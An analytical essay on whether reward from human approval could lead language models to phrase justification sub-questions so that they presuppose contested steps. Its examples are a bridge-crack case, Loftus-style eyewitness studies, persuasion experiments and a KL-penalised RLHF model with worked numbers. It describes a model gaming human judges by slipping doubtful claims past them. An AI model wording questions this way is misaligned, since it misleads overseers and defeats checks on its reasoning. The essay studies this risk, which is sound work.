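# Does training on human approval favour questions that presuppose contested steps?

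## What is a presuppositional question, and where does the human verdict come in?

In a presuppositional question, the speaker takes one claim for granted while asking about another. Someone who asks "When did you stop smoking?" wants a date and takes it for granted that the listener used to smoke and no longer does. Philosophers and linguists have studied such sentences for more than a century. They now matter to artificial intelligence as well, because developers train language models on human approval, and in some proposals the model justifies its conclusions by asking a human judge small questions. If the reward depends on approval, a model might get more of it by asking a question that takes a doubtful step for granted than by asking the judge about that step directly.

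No one appears to have measured this effect directly. There are three kinds of indirect evidence, and none can substitute for another: an argument about what training on human approval would select for, research on how people handle presuppositions, and experiments on trained models that test related effects.

### From a conclusion to a reward

Suppose a city asks a model whether repairs to a bridge can wait, and the model concludes that they can. The city's engineers want to check this conclusion, but the full argument may run to hundreds of pages of sensor readings, load calculations and guesses about traffic. So the model breaks its justification into sub-questions. These are small questions written for a human judge, and the answer to each serves as one step in the justification. The judge answers some or all of them, or looks over the whole set and approves or rejects it. The developer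 turns the response into a number, say 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and adjusts the model to make outputs like the approved ones more likely. The verdict is the judge's approval or rejection when it serves as a training reward in this way.

The bridge argument depends mainly on one step. A girder has a crack that was growing, and the model's case for waiting requires that the growth has stopped. Suppose this step is contested because the readings are noisy and a substantial share of competent engineers would doubt it if asked outright.

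People want schemes of this sort because the judge cannot check the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage must be correct by human judgement. But having an expert read an entire contract to produce a single training label is far too expensive. The paper proposes a debate in which a second model looks for mistakes in the first model's work and a human rules only on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the argument. One assumption is that a human with enough time could have checked the whole argument by reading it.

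In these proofs the human judge appears as an "oracle", computer science's term for a black box that answers queries without revealing its workings. The query is a string of text, z, and the answer is 0 or 1. Because human judgement is fuzzy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as an independent random variable that equals 1 with some probability p(z). In their worked example, a model reviewing studies on caffeine and learning must exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Whether a study has such a flaw is a matter of judgement, so the model might estimate that a human would see one with probability 3/4. If the opposing model disputes this estimate, the question goes to human raters, and the first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

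On matters of judgement, then, the theory's only standard of correctness is the probability of a "yes" to a particular string. Two wordings of the same step are different strings, and the definition allows them to have different probabilities. This matters mainly because the theory also covers queries that people don't write. When the model writes a plan and a step-by-step justification of it, the model influences the wording.

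Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. Human judgement is fallible, and developers commonly train a further model, called a "reward model", to imitate it from a limited number of samples. The paper leaves open whether the theorems could survive an oracle that answers some queries wrongly, and suggests studying a version in which the errors fall on a random subset of queries. Errors linked to a particular style of wording would be a harder case, because a model that writes its own questions could end up writing more of the ones that judges get wrong.

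### What a sentence takes for granted

The classic example of a presupposition is "The king of France is wise", uttered when France has no king. Bertrand Russell treated sentences of this kind as false, because he analysed them as including the claim that a king exists. In 1950 P. F. Strawson argued that the speaker takes the king's existence for granted rather than stating it, and that if there is no king, the sentence is neither true nor false. He called this "a very special and odd sense of 'imply'" (quoted in Cohen's 2008 lecture notes). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the definition that grew out of this dispute: one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false.

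Some words and constructions, which linguists call triggers, signal presuppositions. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them, and the trigger is "stopped". Other triggers include "know", the definite article, and clauses that begin with "before", "after", "since" or "now that". But a trigger doesn't always signal a presupposition. A speaker who says "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" presupposes that Luke was alive, whereas a general who says "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive" does not presuppose that Omar is alive. Counting trigger words would therefore misidentify some presuppositions.

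The most important property of presuppositions here is projection, which means that they survive when a sentence is negated or turned into a question. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" presupposes that somebody stole the tarts and implies that the knave did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" no longer imply that the knave did something illegal, but both still presuppose the theft. Linguists use this survival as their standard test for a presupposition. A listener can still challenge a presupposition, for example by replying that there was no knave, but a simple "no" is not enough.

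When a speaker presupposes something the listener has never heard of, the conversation usually continues without trouble. The linguist Lauri Karttunen observed in 1974 that people do this all the time, and that the listener is "entitled and expected" to fill in what is missing (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The philosopher Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this process accommodation. His rule is that if someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within limits and provided nobody objects. This is why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd, since the first half has already established the second. Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls still has only three. He also noticed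 that debaters use the rule competitively, each trying to get the other to join in presupposing parts of his case.

In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Stalnaker (2002) treats presupposing as something speakers do, and sentences as only evidence of it. To presuppose something is to take it for granted as common ground, the background information that everyone in the conversation shares. In his example of harmless accommodation, Alice excuses herself from a meeting by saying, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport". Bob had no idea that she had a sister, but he accepts it and moves on. He is right to, because both of them assume that Alice knows whether she has one. Stalnaker contrasts this with a daughter who tells her father, "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle next week", when he has not heard of any engagement. He may well believe her, but she has treated as background a piece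 of news that he might be expected to comment on.

Two of Stalnaker's points matter for a human judge. Bob goes along because Alice is in a position to know, but a judge whose job is to check the model cannot rely on that reason without giving up part of the job. Stalnaker also distinguishes acceptance from belief, since people often treat a claim as true for the purposes of a conversation without believing it. A judge may do the same to get on with the question in front of her, and she would then return the same 1 as a judge who was convinced.

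However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accommodation works only if the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. A contested step is contentious by definition, so on this account a competent judge should object to it. But she has to notice the step and see that it is contentious, and we need experiments to find out whether people do.

### The bridge question, worded two ways

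The model can put its case for waiting to the judge in either of these forms:

- Neutral wording: "Has the crack stopped growing?" and then "Would a yearly inspection catch new growth in time?"
- Presuppositional wording: "Now that the crack has stopped growing, would a yearly inspection be enough?"

With the neutral wording, a judge who doubts the contested step answers "no" to the first question, and the argument for waiting fails there. With the presuppositional wording, both "yes" and "no" presuppose the contested step, that the crack has stopped growing. "Yes" means that a yearly inspection is enough for such a crack, and "no" means that it is not, perhaps because the engineers should come every six months.

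To challenge it, she has to say that the crack may not have stopped at all, instead of answering the question. In *CREPE*, a study of false presuppositions in questions that people post online, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) hold that a question with a false presupposition has no direct answer and that the best reply is a correction. An oracle that returns only 0 or 1 cannot return a correction. The judge can press "no" in protest, and the model then loses the reward, but the developer's record shows the same 0 as it would for an engineer who accepts that the crack has stopped and merely wants more frequent inspections.

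The neutral wording also has presuppositions. "The crack" presupposes that there is a crack, and "stopped" presupposes that it was growing. Nobody disputes either claim. A model that tried to remove every presupposition would never finish, because it would have to ask whether there is a crack, and before that whether there is a bridge. Most presuppositions are harmless, and speakers could not do without them. So "presuppositional wording" here means only wording that takes for granted a *step of the justification*, whether that step is true or false. Neutral wording asks the judge about that step as a separate question.

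Later steps may build on earlier ones. If the judge has just agreed that the crack has stopped growing, a follow-up that begins "now that the crack has stopped growing" only refers back to her own answer. The same wording is a problem if she was never asked whether it had stopped. The problem is worse when each judge sees a single step, as in the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because she may assume that someone else has already approved the rest. Their protocol has the human judge a disputed step *given* the earlier steps on which it depends, so some dependence is unavoidable. Asking "Suppose that the crack has stopped growing. Would a yearly inspection then be enough?" makes the dependence explicit and leaves the supposition open for someone to test elsewhere.

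### Similar faults, and three ways the wording can come about

*Did they answer?* (Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,000 exchanges from hearings in the US Congress, distinguishes presuppositional wording from leading questions. A leading question pushes the listener towards one answer. "The crack has stopped growing, hasn't it?" does this, but a judge who says "no" has still rejected the contested step. One question can have both features. A member of Congress told a witness that, with proper backups of the records required by law, including what "she deleted from the server", he would have had all the emails, "wouldn't you?" The tag pushes for a "yes", but instead of answering "yes" or "no", the witness attacked the presupposition by replying that not all emails are official records.

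An ambiguous question has a different problem. "Is the crack stable?" might mean that the crack is not growing or that it is not dangerous, and the model may count a judge's "yes" to one as a "yes" to the other. The judge did consider a claim, though perhaps the wrong one. A plain false statement, such as "The crack has stopped growing" when it has not, states the claim openly, so the judge can reject it. A presupposition can also be true. If the crack really has stopped growing, the question that begins with "now that" presupposes something true, but the judge still has not checked it.

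People often write such questions without trying to manipulate anyone. Yu and colleagues examined about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and found a false presupposition in roughly a quarter of them. One user, for example, asked how power plants store current, which they do not do. That user had nothing to gain from the mistake and had simply misunderstood something. The figure depends on annotators' judgments of what each question takes for granted, and they did not always agree. Still, it is a reason not to treat every bad presupposition as a tactic.

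The model's question about the crack could likewise arise in more than one way and still be worded the same. Presuppositional wording is accidental when it would occur just as often if it had no effect on the verdict, for instance because the engineering reports in the model's training data are full of phrases like "now that". It is strategic when the model uses it because of its effect on the verdict, whether training selected it or the model chose it for that purpose. Strategic wording is also deliberate when the model represents that the wording will lead the judge to overlook the step, and chooses it for that reason.

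## Do people let presupposed claims pass more easily than stated ones?

Reward for approval can favour presuppositional wording only if that wording wins more approval. For example, if 60 of every 100 judges approve the case for postponing the bridge repairs when the model asks outright whether the crack has stopped growing, and 65 approve it when the model takes this for granted, the presuppositional wording has an approval advantage of 5 percentage points. If judges approve both versions equally often, the advantage is zero and the reward favours neither. The advantage can also be negative, because judges may resent a question that assumes too much.

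There are no direct measurements, so the best evidence comes from psychologists, who have compared presupposed claims with openly raised ones since the 1970s. Most of their studies questioned people who had watched filmed accidents or asked readers to rate advertisements. People usually accept a claim more readily when it is presupposed, but the effect is often small and depends a lot on who is speaking and what the listener already has reason to believe.

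### What witnesses remember

Much of the evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes four experiments in which 490 people watched short films and then answered questions about them. Some questions presupposed an object or a number, which Loftus later asked about directly.

In one experiment, 150 students watched a film in which a car ran a stop sign and caused a five-car collision. Researchers then asked half of them how fast the car was going "when it ran the stop sign", and the other half how fast it was going "when it turned right". At the end of the same ten-question form, 53% of the first group said they had seen a stop sign, against 35% of the second. The sign really was in the film, so mentioning it may simply have refreshed a true memory.

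That explanation does not work for false presuppositions. After watching a film in which eight demonstrators disrupted a class, some students answered a question about "the leader of the four demonstrators", while others answered one that mentioned twelve. A week later, the first group recalled 6.4 demonstrators on average and the second recalled 8.9. Other students watched a film of a car accident that showed no barn. Of the 75 who answered a question about a car passing "the barn", 13 later reported seeing one, compared with 2 of the 75 whose question didn't mention it.

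Loftus next tested whether the word "barn" alone could have planted the idea, without a presupposition. The test used a new film and five things that did not appear in it. Fifty students answered direct questions about these things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another fifty answered questions that presupposed them, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?", and fifty more answered only filler questions. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions. Students who had earlier read the presupposing questions said "yes" 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for those who had read the direct questions and 8.4% for those who had read only filler. The gap between 29.2% and 15.6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 15.6% and 8.4% could be.

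For the bridge question, this is the most useful comparison in the witness research, because the direct questions correspond to neutral wording. They raised the possibility of a school bus openly, and each student could reject it immediately. But the paired questions also differed in how much they gave a student to imagine. Children boarding a school bus make a fuller scene than a bus alone, which may explain some of the effect. Even after the presupposing questions, about 70% of the answers were correct.

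A bigger difficulty is that these are memories after a week, whereas a model's reward depends on the verdict the judge gives immediately. Loftus describes an earlier experiment in the same paper that is closer to the judge's situation. A hundred students watched a film of a car accident and immediately answered questions that began either "Did you see the..." or "Did you see a...", as in "Did you see the broken headlight?" Those who read "the" were more likely to report having seen the object, whether or not it was in the film. The delay also matters less when a judge answers many sub-questions in a row. If an early one presupposes that the crack has stopped growing, she may be more likely to answer "yes" to a later one about whether it has, much as the students were with the stop sign.

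### A chatbot asks the questions

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment with AI in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Fifty of them then took a memory test without any interview. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. These 150 were split equally between a survey form, a chat with a scripted "police chatbot", and a chat with a version that also commented on their answers.

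| How people met the misleading questions | False memories, out of five possible |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% |
| Survey form | 21.6% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% |

The difference between the survey form and the scripted chatbot was well within chance, so a misleading question does not seem to become much more effective just because a chatbot asks it. The comments did add to the effect, but Chan and colleagues had instructed GPT-4, which wrote them, to confirm wrong answers to the misleading questions and elaborate on them. They had also written the questions themselves, so the experiment is evidence about how such questions affect people, not about whether a model would come up with them unprompted.

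It also lacks a group that got the same questions in neutral wording. Misleading questions on a form doubled the rate of false memories compared with no questions, but part of that increase might have come from merely mentioning a car.

In one exchange, the participant did notice the presupposition. When the chatbot asked about "the robber with the tattoo", the participant replied that they weren't sure there had been one. The chatbot answered that this did not match the records and that the tattoo might have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo. This is one anecdote, and the outcome depended on the chatbot's false feedback, but it suggests that noticing a presupposition once may not protect someone for the rest of the conversation.

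### When the speaker has something to gain

The students in the 1975 experiments did not know who had written the questions or why. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, suspected that the effect depended on this. They complained that the presuppositions reached the students "as though they come from heaven", whereas in ordinary life a listener usually has some idea of what the speaker wants.

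In one experiment, 106 students saw six slides of a staged collision and answered 13 questions about it. The neutral version asked whether "anything" on the street corner could have blocked the driver's view. The presupposing version asked whether "the bushes" could have done so, although the slides showed no bushes. Some students who got the presupposing version were also told that the questions came from the lawyer of the driver who had struck the other car. Two days later, all the students were asked whether they had seen four objects that were not in the slides. On average, they reported seeing 0.43 of the four after neutral questions, 0.94 after presupposing questions with no source given, and 0.54 after presupposing questions attributed to the lawyer. The last result was not significantly different from the neutral one.

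In a second experiment, the doubtful speaker had seen the accident, so students could not discount him, as they might have the lawyer, for not having been there. Dodd and Bradshaw gave 111 high-school students a written account of the same collision, with or without three presupposed false details. When the account was attributed to an innocent bystander, the false details raised the average number of nonexistent objects that students reported from 0.58 to 1.11 out of three. When it was attributed to the driver who had caused the accident, the average was 0.78, again not significantly above the neutral figure. An apparent motive to mislead therefore seems enough to make people wary. General suspicion does not explain the results well, since the wary students answered the filler questions much as everyone else did.

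Each group had fewer than 40 people, however, so these experiments could easily have missed a modest remaining effect. In both, the suspicious students still reported slightly more nonexistent objects than the students who had been given no false presuppositions.

Dodd and Bradshaw also recorded how students answered the critical questions the first time, and the presuppositions did not increase agreement. Students said "yes" to an average of 0.18 of the four neutral questions, 0.14 of the presupposing questions without a source, and 0.06 of those from the lawyer. The comparison is rough, because it is harder to say "yes" about "the red car" than about "the car". Still, it is a reason not to treat a change in memory as a gain in approval, since the wording that altered what students remembered two days later did not get more of them to agree at the time.

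A model rewarded for approval is in some ways like the lawyer, because it does better when the judge says "yes", whether or not the crack has stopped growing. But the judge may not think of it that way. The students in the first experiment had a note that named the lawyer and included the instruction "Consider the source of these questions". A judge who rates a courteous assistant's answers all day has no such reminder unless someone gives her one. She may also trust the model because it has processed thousands of pages of sensor readings that she hasn't seen, and such trust is often reasonable.

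### Three tests of persuasion

The witness experiments tested memory, but a judge's job is closer to deciding whether she finds something convincing. Three experiments with German speakers tested persuasion more directly. Participants read pairs of sentences from an advertisement or a political report. The first sentence set the context, and the second made a claim with or without a presupposition trigger. Participants rated the claim on four seven-point scales, including how trustworthy it seemed and how much it motivated them, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a persuasiveness score.

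They also varied whether the context sentence supported what the claim would presuppose or gave it little or no support. The last two columns of the table give the difference in persuasiveness between the claim with the trigger and the claim without it.

| Trigger | Participants | Material | Context gives little support | Context gives support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "too" (*auch*) | 124 | Advertisements for green products | +0.23 | −0.09 (not significant) |
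| "again" (*wieder*) | 83 | Advertisements for non-prescription remedies | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| Verbs like "know", which presuppose that what follows is true | 76 | Politicians' statements on equal opportunities | +0.59 | +0.05 (not significant) |

In all three experiments, presupposing helped only when the reader had not yet been given grounds for the presupposition. If the same holds for the bridge judge, "now that the crack has stopped growing" should help the model when nobody has asked her about the crack, but not when she has just agreed that it has stopped. Averaged over both contexts, "too" and "again" made almost no difference (4.43 against 4.37, and 3.91 against 3.86), which suggests that a model would not benefit from adding triggers to its questions regardless of context.

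The experiment with "again" also contains the one case where presupposing did significantly worse. The supporting context said, for example, that hair and nail problems are often a sign of iron deficiency, and the advertisement then said, with or without "again", that the product makes up for the deficiency. Readers found the version with "again" less persuasive by about a quarter of a point. The researchers suggest that the plain version was the more familiar kind of advertisement.

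When the context gave little support, readers first read that such problems are *seldom* a sign of iron deficiency. They therefore had some reason to doubt the deficiency that the advertisement then presupposed, but "again" still made the claim more persuasive. Of the conditions in the three experiments, this one is probably the closest to a contested step.

The advantage for "too" was 0.23 points, roughly a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation of about 1.5. For the verbs, the advantage was about half a standard deviation. But I would not attribute this larger figure to presupposing a claim rather than stating it, because the comparison verbs, such as "believe" and "assume", report the claim as somebody's opinion. Writing that a politician *knows* that women earn less commits the writer to the pay gap, while writing that she *believes* it does not. Readers may have found the pay gap more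 persuasive as a fact than as an opinion, and they might have found it just as persuasive if the writer had stated it outright.

All three experiments are also limited because participants only reported how persuasive a claim seemed. Nobody checked whether they changed their minds or bought the shampoo. A judge can likewise find a question smooth and persuasive but still reject the step it presupposes.

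The researchers expected readers who cared about a subject to be more willing to accept an unsupported presupposition. They found no consistent evidence for this, but they also found no sign that caring made readers more critical. In the remedy advertisements, the presupposing versions did better relative to the plain ones among people who were more concerned about their health.

### Less thought or more?

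Political advisers were using presupposition to persuade voters long before the experiments on it. Julie Sedivy, who writes about language and persuasion, describes an example in Language Log's *Presupposition and boasting instructions for politicians*. Bill Clinton's advisers found that voters either already knew about his achievements or didn't believe in them, so they had him mention each achievement while talking about something else. One suggested line was that the 100,000 extra police officers he had put on the street could not end crime alone, so anti-drug funding had to stay in the budget. Sedivy suspected that listeners examine such background claims less closely than the main claim, but when she wrote the post in 2011 she knew of nobody who had tested this.

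The linguist Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, proposes that presupposed claims get past people more easily because people think about them less. In this theory, a plain statement is an open attempt to change what the listener believes, and people have learned to resist such attempts. A presupposition presents the claim as something the listener already accepts, so the listener doesn't notice an attempt to resist. People also trust conclusions they regard as their own. And since conversation moves too fast for anyone to check everything, listeners save effort on whatever a speaker marks as already known.

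Some of the evidence that presupposed claims pass more easily comes from what persuaders do. In a collection of Italian texts, Lombardi Vallauri and a colleague found that wording that implicitly conveyed doubtful claims took up 21% of political speeches and 0.08% of university lectures. I put limited weight on these figures because someone had to judge which claims were doubtful, and politicians could be wrong about what works.

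The Moses illusion is better evidence. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most said two, although in the Bible Noah took the animals. The question presupposes that Moses took them and directs attention to their number. In later experiments, people noticed the mistake more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in a version that emphasised the animals instead of Moses.

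The illusion is relevant to a competent judge because even people who know the right answer can fall for it. But it does seem to depend on the false term resembling the true one. Moses and Noah are both biblical patriarchs, and a reader who is skimming registers "patriarch" and moves on. "The crack has stopped growing" does not resemble a true statement that an engineer might confuse it with. If she let it pass, it would be because the claim is plausible and the question is about something else.

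Measurements suggest that people put more effort into processing new information when it is presupposed than when it is stated. In the German experiment with political statements, the researchers tracked readers' eyes. Readers spent an average of 3.8 seconds on sentences with verbs like "know" when the context had not supported the presupposition, and 2.6 seconds when it had. With verbs like "believe", they spent 2.5 seconds on sentences in the unsupported context. So the presuppositions that persuaded best were also the ones that readers spent longest on. When Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues presented the same new information as a presupposition or as a statement, the presupposition produced the stronger N400, an electrical brain response that they take as a sign of extra processing. They had expected the presupposition to take less effort.

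The German researchers concluded that the effort itself may persuade readers, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Marina Sbisà. When a reader accommodates a new presupposition, she has to revise her sense of what she and the writer agree on, and the rest of the message then seems to come from someone who shares her views. Lombardi Vallauri keeps his theory by distinguishing the effort of adding a presupposition from the effort of evaluating it. On his account, the reader searches her memory for something the writer presents as familiar, fails to find it, and has to add it, which uses up attention she could have spent asking whether the claim is true.

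Reading times cannot settle which of the two explanations is right, because they show that people worked harder but not what they were working on. Giving a judge more time should let her recover and examine the claim if accommodation merely distracts her, but it may do little if accommodation persuades her by making the model seem like someone she agrees with. The German researchers propose a related experiment, in which people would evaluate claims while a second task competes for their attention.

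### A judge who is paid to look

An engineer judging the bridge argument should be harder to mislead than the students in the witness experiments. The students had seen a film once and had to rely on memory, while she can check the sensor readings. The false details in the experiments, such as the barn, were also too mundane for anyone to have a reason to doubt them, whereas a competent engineer knows that the whole question may depend on whether the crack is still growing.

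The judge also has instructions to check, and people who are trying to verify a sentence do fairly well even with presuppositions. Lombardi Vallauri describes experiments in which people compared sentences with pictures. They nearly always judged the sentences correctly, but took longer to reject one when the false part was presupposed. A delay like this would give the model no advantage with a judge who has plenty of time, but it might with one who is paid per item. According to research on persuasion summarised by Language Log, the quality of an argument matters most to people who have something at stake and no distractions. Being paid per item gives a judge a stake in finishing, but not necessarily in whether the presupposed step is correct.

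The wariness that protected students from the lawyer would not help a rater much if she saw only one step of the argument. She might distrust the model completely and still assume that a colleague has checked the earlier steps.

The choice of trigger may matter too. In *Recalling presupposed information*, Masia, Garassino and colleagues tested what Italian readers retained from politicians' tweets. Readers seemed to pay more attention to presuppositions from verbs of change, such as "stop", than to those from definite descriptions, such as "the failure of this government". If this holds for judges, "now that the crack has stopped growing" would presuppose the contested step more conspicuously than "given the stability of the crack". But remembering a claim is different from approving it, and nobody has run the comparison on approval.

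A judge who notices a presupposition still has to challenge it. Cummins, Amaral and Katsos (2012), in *Experimental Investigations of the Typology of Presupposition Triggers*, asked 30 students to rate how natural replies to questions sounded. After "Did Julia stop smoking?", the reply "No, she smokes" answers the question, while "No, she didn't use to smoke" rejects its presupposition. The students rated replies that rejected the presupposition as less natural than replies that answered the question, and took longer to rate them when the question used "stop", "continue" or "only". This was a small pilot study, and the students rated replies rather than giving their own. Still, the result fits the common experience that objecting to a question feels more awkward than answering it.

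So presuppositional wording gains approvals overall only if it wins over more judges who doubt the claim than it loses among those who accept it. Suppose that 40 of the 100 judges from the start of this section doubt that the crack has stopped, while the other 60 accept it and would approve the rest of the argument. With neutral wording, the model gets 60 approvals. With presuppositional wording, if 10 of the doubters let the claim pass and approve, and 5 of the others reject the question because it presumes too much, the model gets 65. If only 3 doubters let it pass, the model gets 58, fewer than with neutral wording. The experiments give reason to think that some doubters would let the claim pass, at least when they are hurried or unsuspecting. There is much less evidence on how many people would penalise the wording of a claim they accept. The closest is the advertisement with the unnecessary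 "again", which readers did mark down.

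## How would reward for approval change the wording of questions?

If presuppositional wording wins even a few extra approvals, training on the verdict could make it more common. The argument that it would do so needs four conditions:

1. The model sometimes uses presuppositional wording before any training on the verdict.
2. The wording has a positive approval advantage.
3. The reward reaches the choice of wording. That is, a different wording can earn a different reward, and training can then make that wording more or less likely.
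4. Nothing else in training penalises the wording by as much as it gains.

Language models almost certainly ask questions that presuppose contested steps before any training on approval, because the text they learn from is full of phrases like "now that". It is much less certain that people approve more of questions worded this way, because the wording's effect on people varies so much with the speaker and the context. Reward for approval does not affect the wording if a fixed template supplies the questions, or if the developer rewards the model only for conclusions that turn out to be right. Training could penalise such wording if an opposing model earned reward by pointing out unexamined steps.

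### One choice of wording

Suppose the model has settled the content of its bridge argument and only has to choose how to word the step about the crack. It uses the presuppositional wording with probability s and the neutral wording with probability 1 − s. A single adjustable number inside the model, called a logit and written θ, sets this probability:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A logit of zero gives a probability of one half, and a higher logit gives a higher probability. Let P be the chance that the judge approves the whole justification with the presuppositional wording, and N the chance that she approves it with the neutral wording. The expected approval is then

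J = sP + (1 − s)N

Reinforcement learning typically moves θ in whichever direction raises J, by an amount proportional to the slope of J. Since s changes with θ at the rate s(1 − s), the slope is

dJ/dθ = s(1 − s)(P − N)

The last factor, P − N, is the approval advantage. The wording becomes more common if it is positive and less common if it is negative. The factor s(1 − s) affects only how fast this happens. It is 0.25 when the model uses the wording half the time, 0.09 at 10% of the time, and about 0.001 at once in a thousand justifications. At s = 0 the slope is zero, even if judges would have liked the wording very much.

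In practice, the training algorithm estimates the slope from justifications that the model writes. If the model would use the wording once in a million justifications and writes 100,000 during training, there is about a 90% chance that the wording never appears, in which case no verdict can reinforce it. A rare wording also spreads slowly at first. With a constant step size, a model that starts out using the wording in 1% of justifications needs about eight times as many updates to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%.

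In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result that contains the same factor. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on human approval, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They show that the change in how often a model exhibits any yes-or-no behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p) times a gap in reward between outputs with and without the behaviour, where p is the behaviour's starting frequency. Training therefore has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses false beliefs to begin with.

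### How far a penalty lets the wording spread

With only the approval reward, a positive advantage of any size would keep pushing s towards 1. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model starts out using the presuppositional wording with probability s₀, training aims to maximise

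sP + (1 − s)N − β [ s log(s/s₀) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − s₀)) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

log(s/(1 − s)) = log(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + (P − N)/β

The left side is the logarithm of the new odds of the wording, and the first term on the right is the logarithm of the old odds. At the optimum, training has therefore multiplied the odds by exp(advantage/β). A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, so a modest advantage changes the wording a lot only when β is small. Only the size of β relative to the reward matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Here an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.

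*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to earlier work in control theory. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the version for any number of possible outputs, which multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Shapira and colleagues use the same formula, but their β is the inverse of the one here.

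This optimum is an idealisation. Shapira and colleagues note that practical algorithms approximate it only when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. A real training run may stop well short of the optimum.

### The bridge example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the case for postponing repairs depends on three sub-questions, and judges approve them with these probabilities:

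- "Will traffic stay within the bridge's load limit?" (0.9)
- "Would a yearly inspection catch new growth in time?" (0.9)
- "Has the crack stopped growing?" (0.5)

If the answers are independent and the justification passes only when judges approve all three, it passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405.

The presuppositional version drops the question about the crack and changes the one about inspections to "Now that the crack has stopped growing, would a yearly inspection be enough?" Suppose judges approve this combined question with probability 0.8, slightly lower than for the plain question about inspections. The justification then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the approval advantage is 0.315.

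Suppose the model initially uses this wording 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(3.15), or about 23, and the model then uses the wording about 72% of the time. With β = 0.3, training multiplies the odds by about 2.9, and the frequency rises to only about 24%. So the developer's choice of β can matter as much as the judges' behaviour.

The rule for combining the answers also matters. If the developer rewarded the average approval per question instead of requiring every question to pass, the reward would rise from 0.77 to 0.85, and the wording would reach only about 20% at β = 0.1.

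### Two sources of the gain

The combined question helps the model because nobody votes on whether the crack has stopped growing, and because the words "now that" encourage the judge to take the claim for granted while she thinks about inspections.

A third version of the argument, in which the model leaves the step out and asks, "Would a yearly inspection be enough?", can separate these effects. Judges don't vote on whether the crack has stopped growing, and the question doesn't presuppose that it has. A careful judge who suspects that it is still growing will answer "no". If judges approve this question with probability 0.6, the justification passes with probability 0.54. The missing vote would account for 0.135 of the total gain of 0.315, and accommodation for the remaining 0.18.

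Leaving out a doubtful step is also a fault in a justification, but a different one. An experiment that compared only the neutral and presuppositional versions would mix the two faults. It could show a large advantage even if "now that" had no effect.

The model gains from the combined question only if judges approve it often enough to make up for the two questions it replaces. If c is the probability that they approve it, the condition is

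0.9 × c > 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5

The traffic question cancels out, which leaves c > 0.45. The combined question would get 45% approval if every judge who doubts the step voted "no" in protest and every other judge answered as she would the plain question about inspections.

The trade-off between winning over doubters and putting off other judges also has a general form. Let q be the share of judges who approve the step when the model asks about it openly. Let t be the share of doubters who let the presupposition pass, and k the share of the other judges who reject the combined question because it presumes too much. The wording then has a positive advantage when

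(1 − q)t > qk

If half the judges doubt the step, this only requires doubters to let it pass more often than the others object to the wording.

### Contested steps and settled ones

Now suppose the step is settled. Judges approve it with probability 0.95 when asked openly and approve the combined question with probability 0.88. The rest of the example stays the same.

| | Contested step | Settled step |
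|---|---|---|
| Approval of the step when asked openly | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Approval of the combined question | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Break-even approval for the combined question | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| Whole justification, neutral wording | 0.405 | 0.770 |
| Whole justification, presuppositional wording | 0.720 | 0.792 |
| Approval advantage | 0.315 | about 0.02 |
| Share of the wording after training, β = 0.1 (from 10%) | 72% | 12% |
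| Share of the wording after training, β = 0.3 (from 10%) | 24% | 11% |

Judges could behave the same way in both cases, since both columns fit a population in which about 79% of doubters let the presupposition pass and about 1% of supporters object to the wording. The advantage is smaller for the settled step because it has fewer doubters who might let the presupposition pass and more supporters who might object. If 5% of supporters objected instead of 1%, the advantage would become slightly negative for the settled step but would still be about 0.30 for the contested one.

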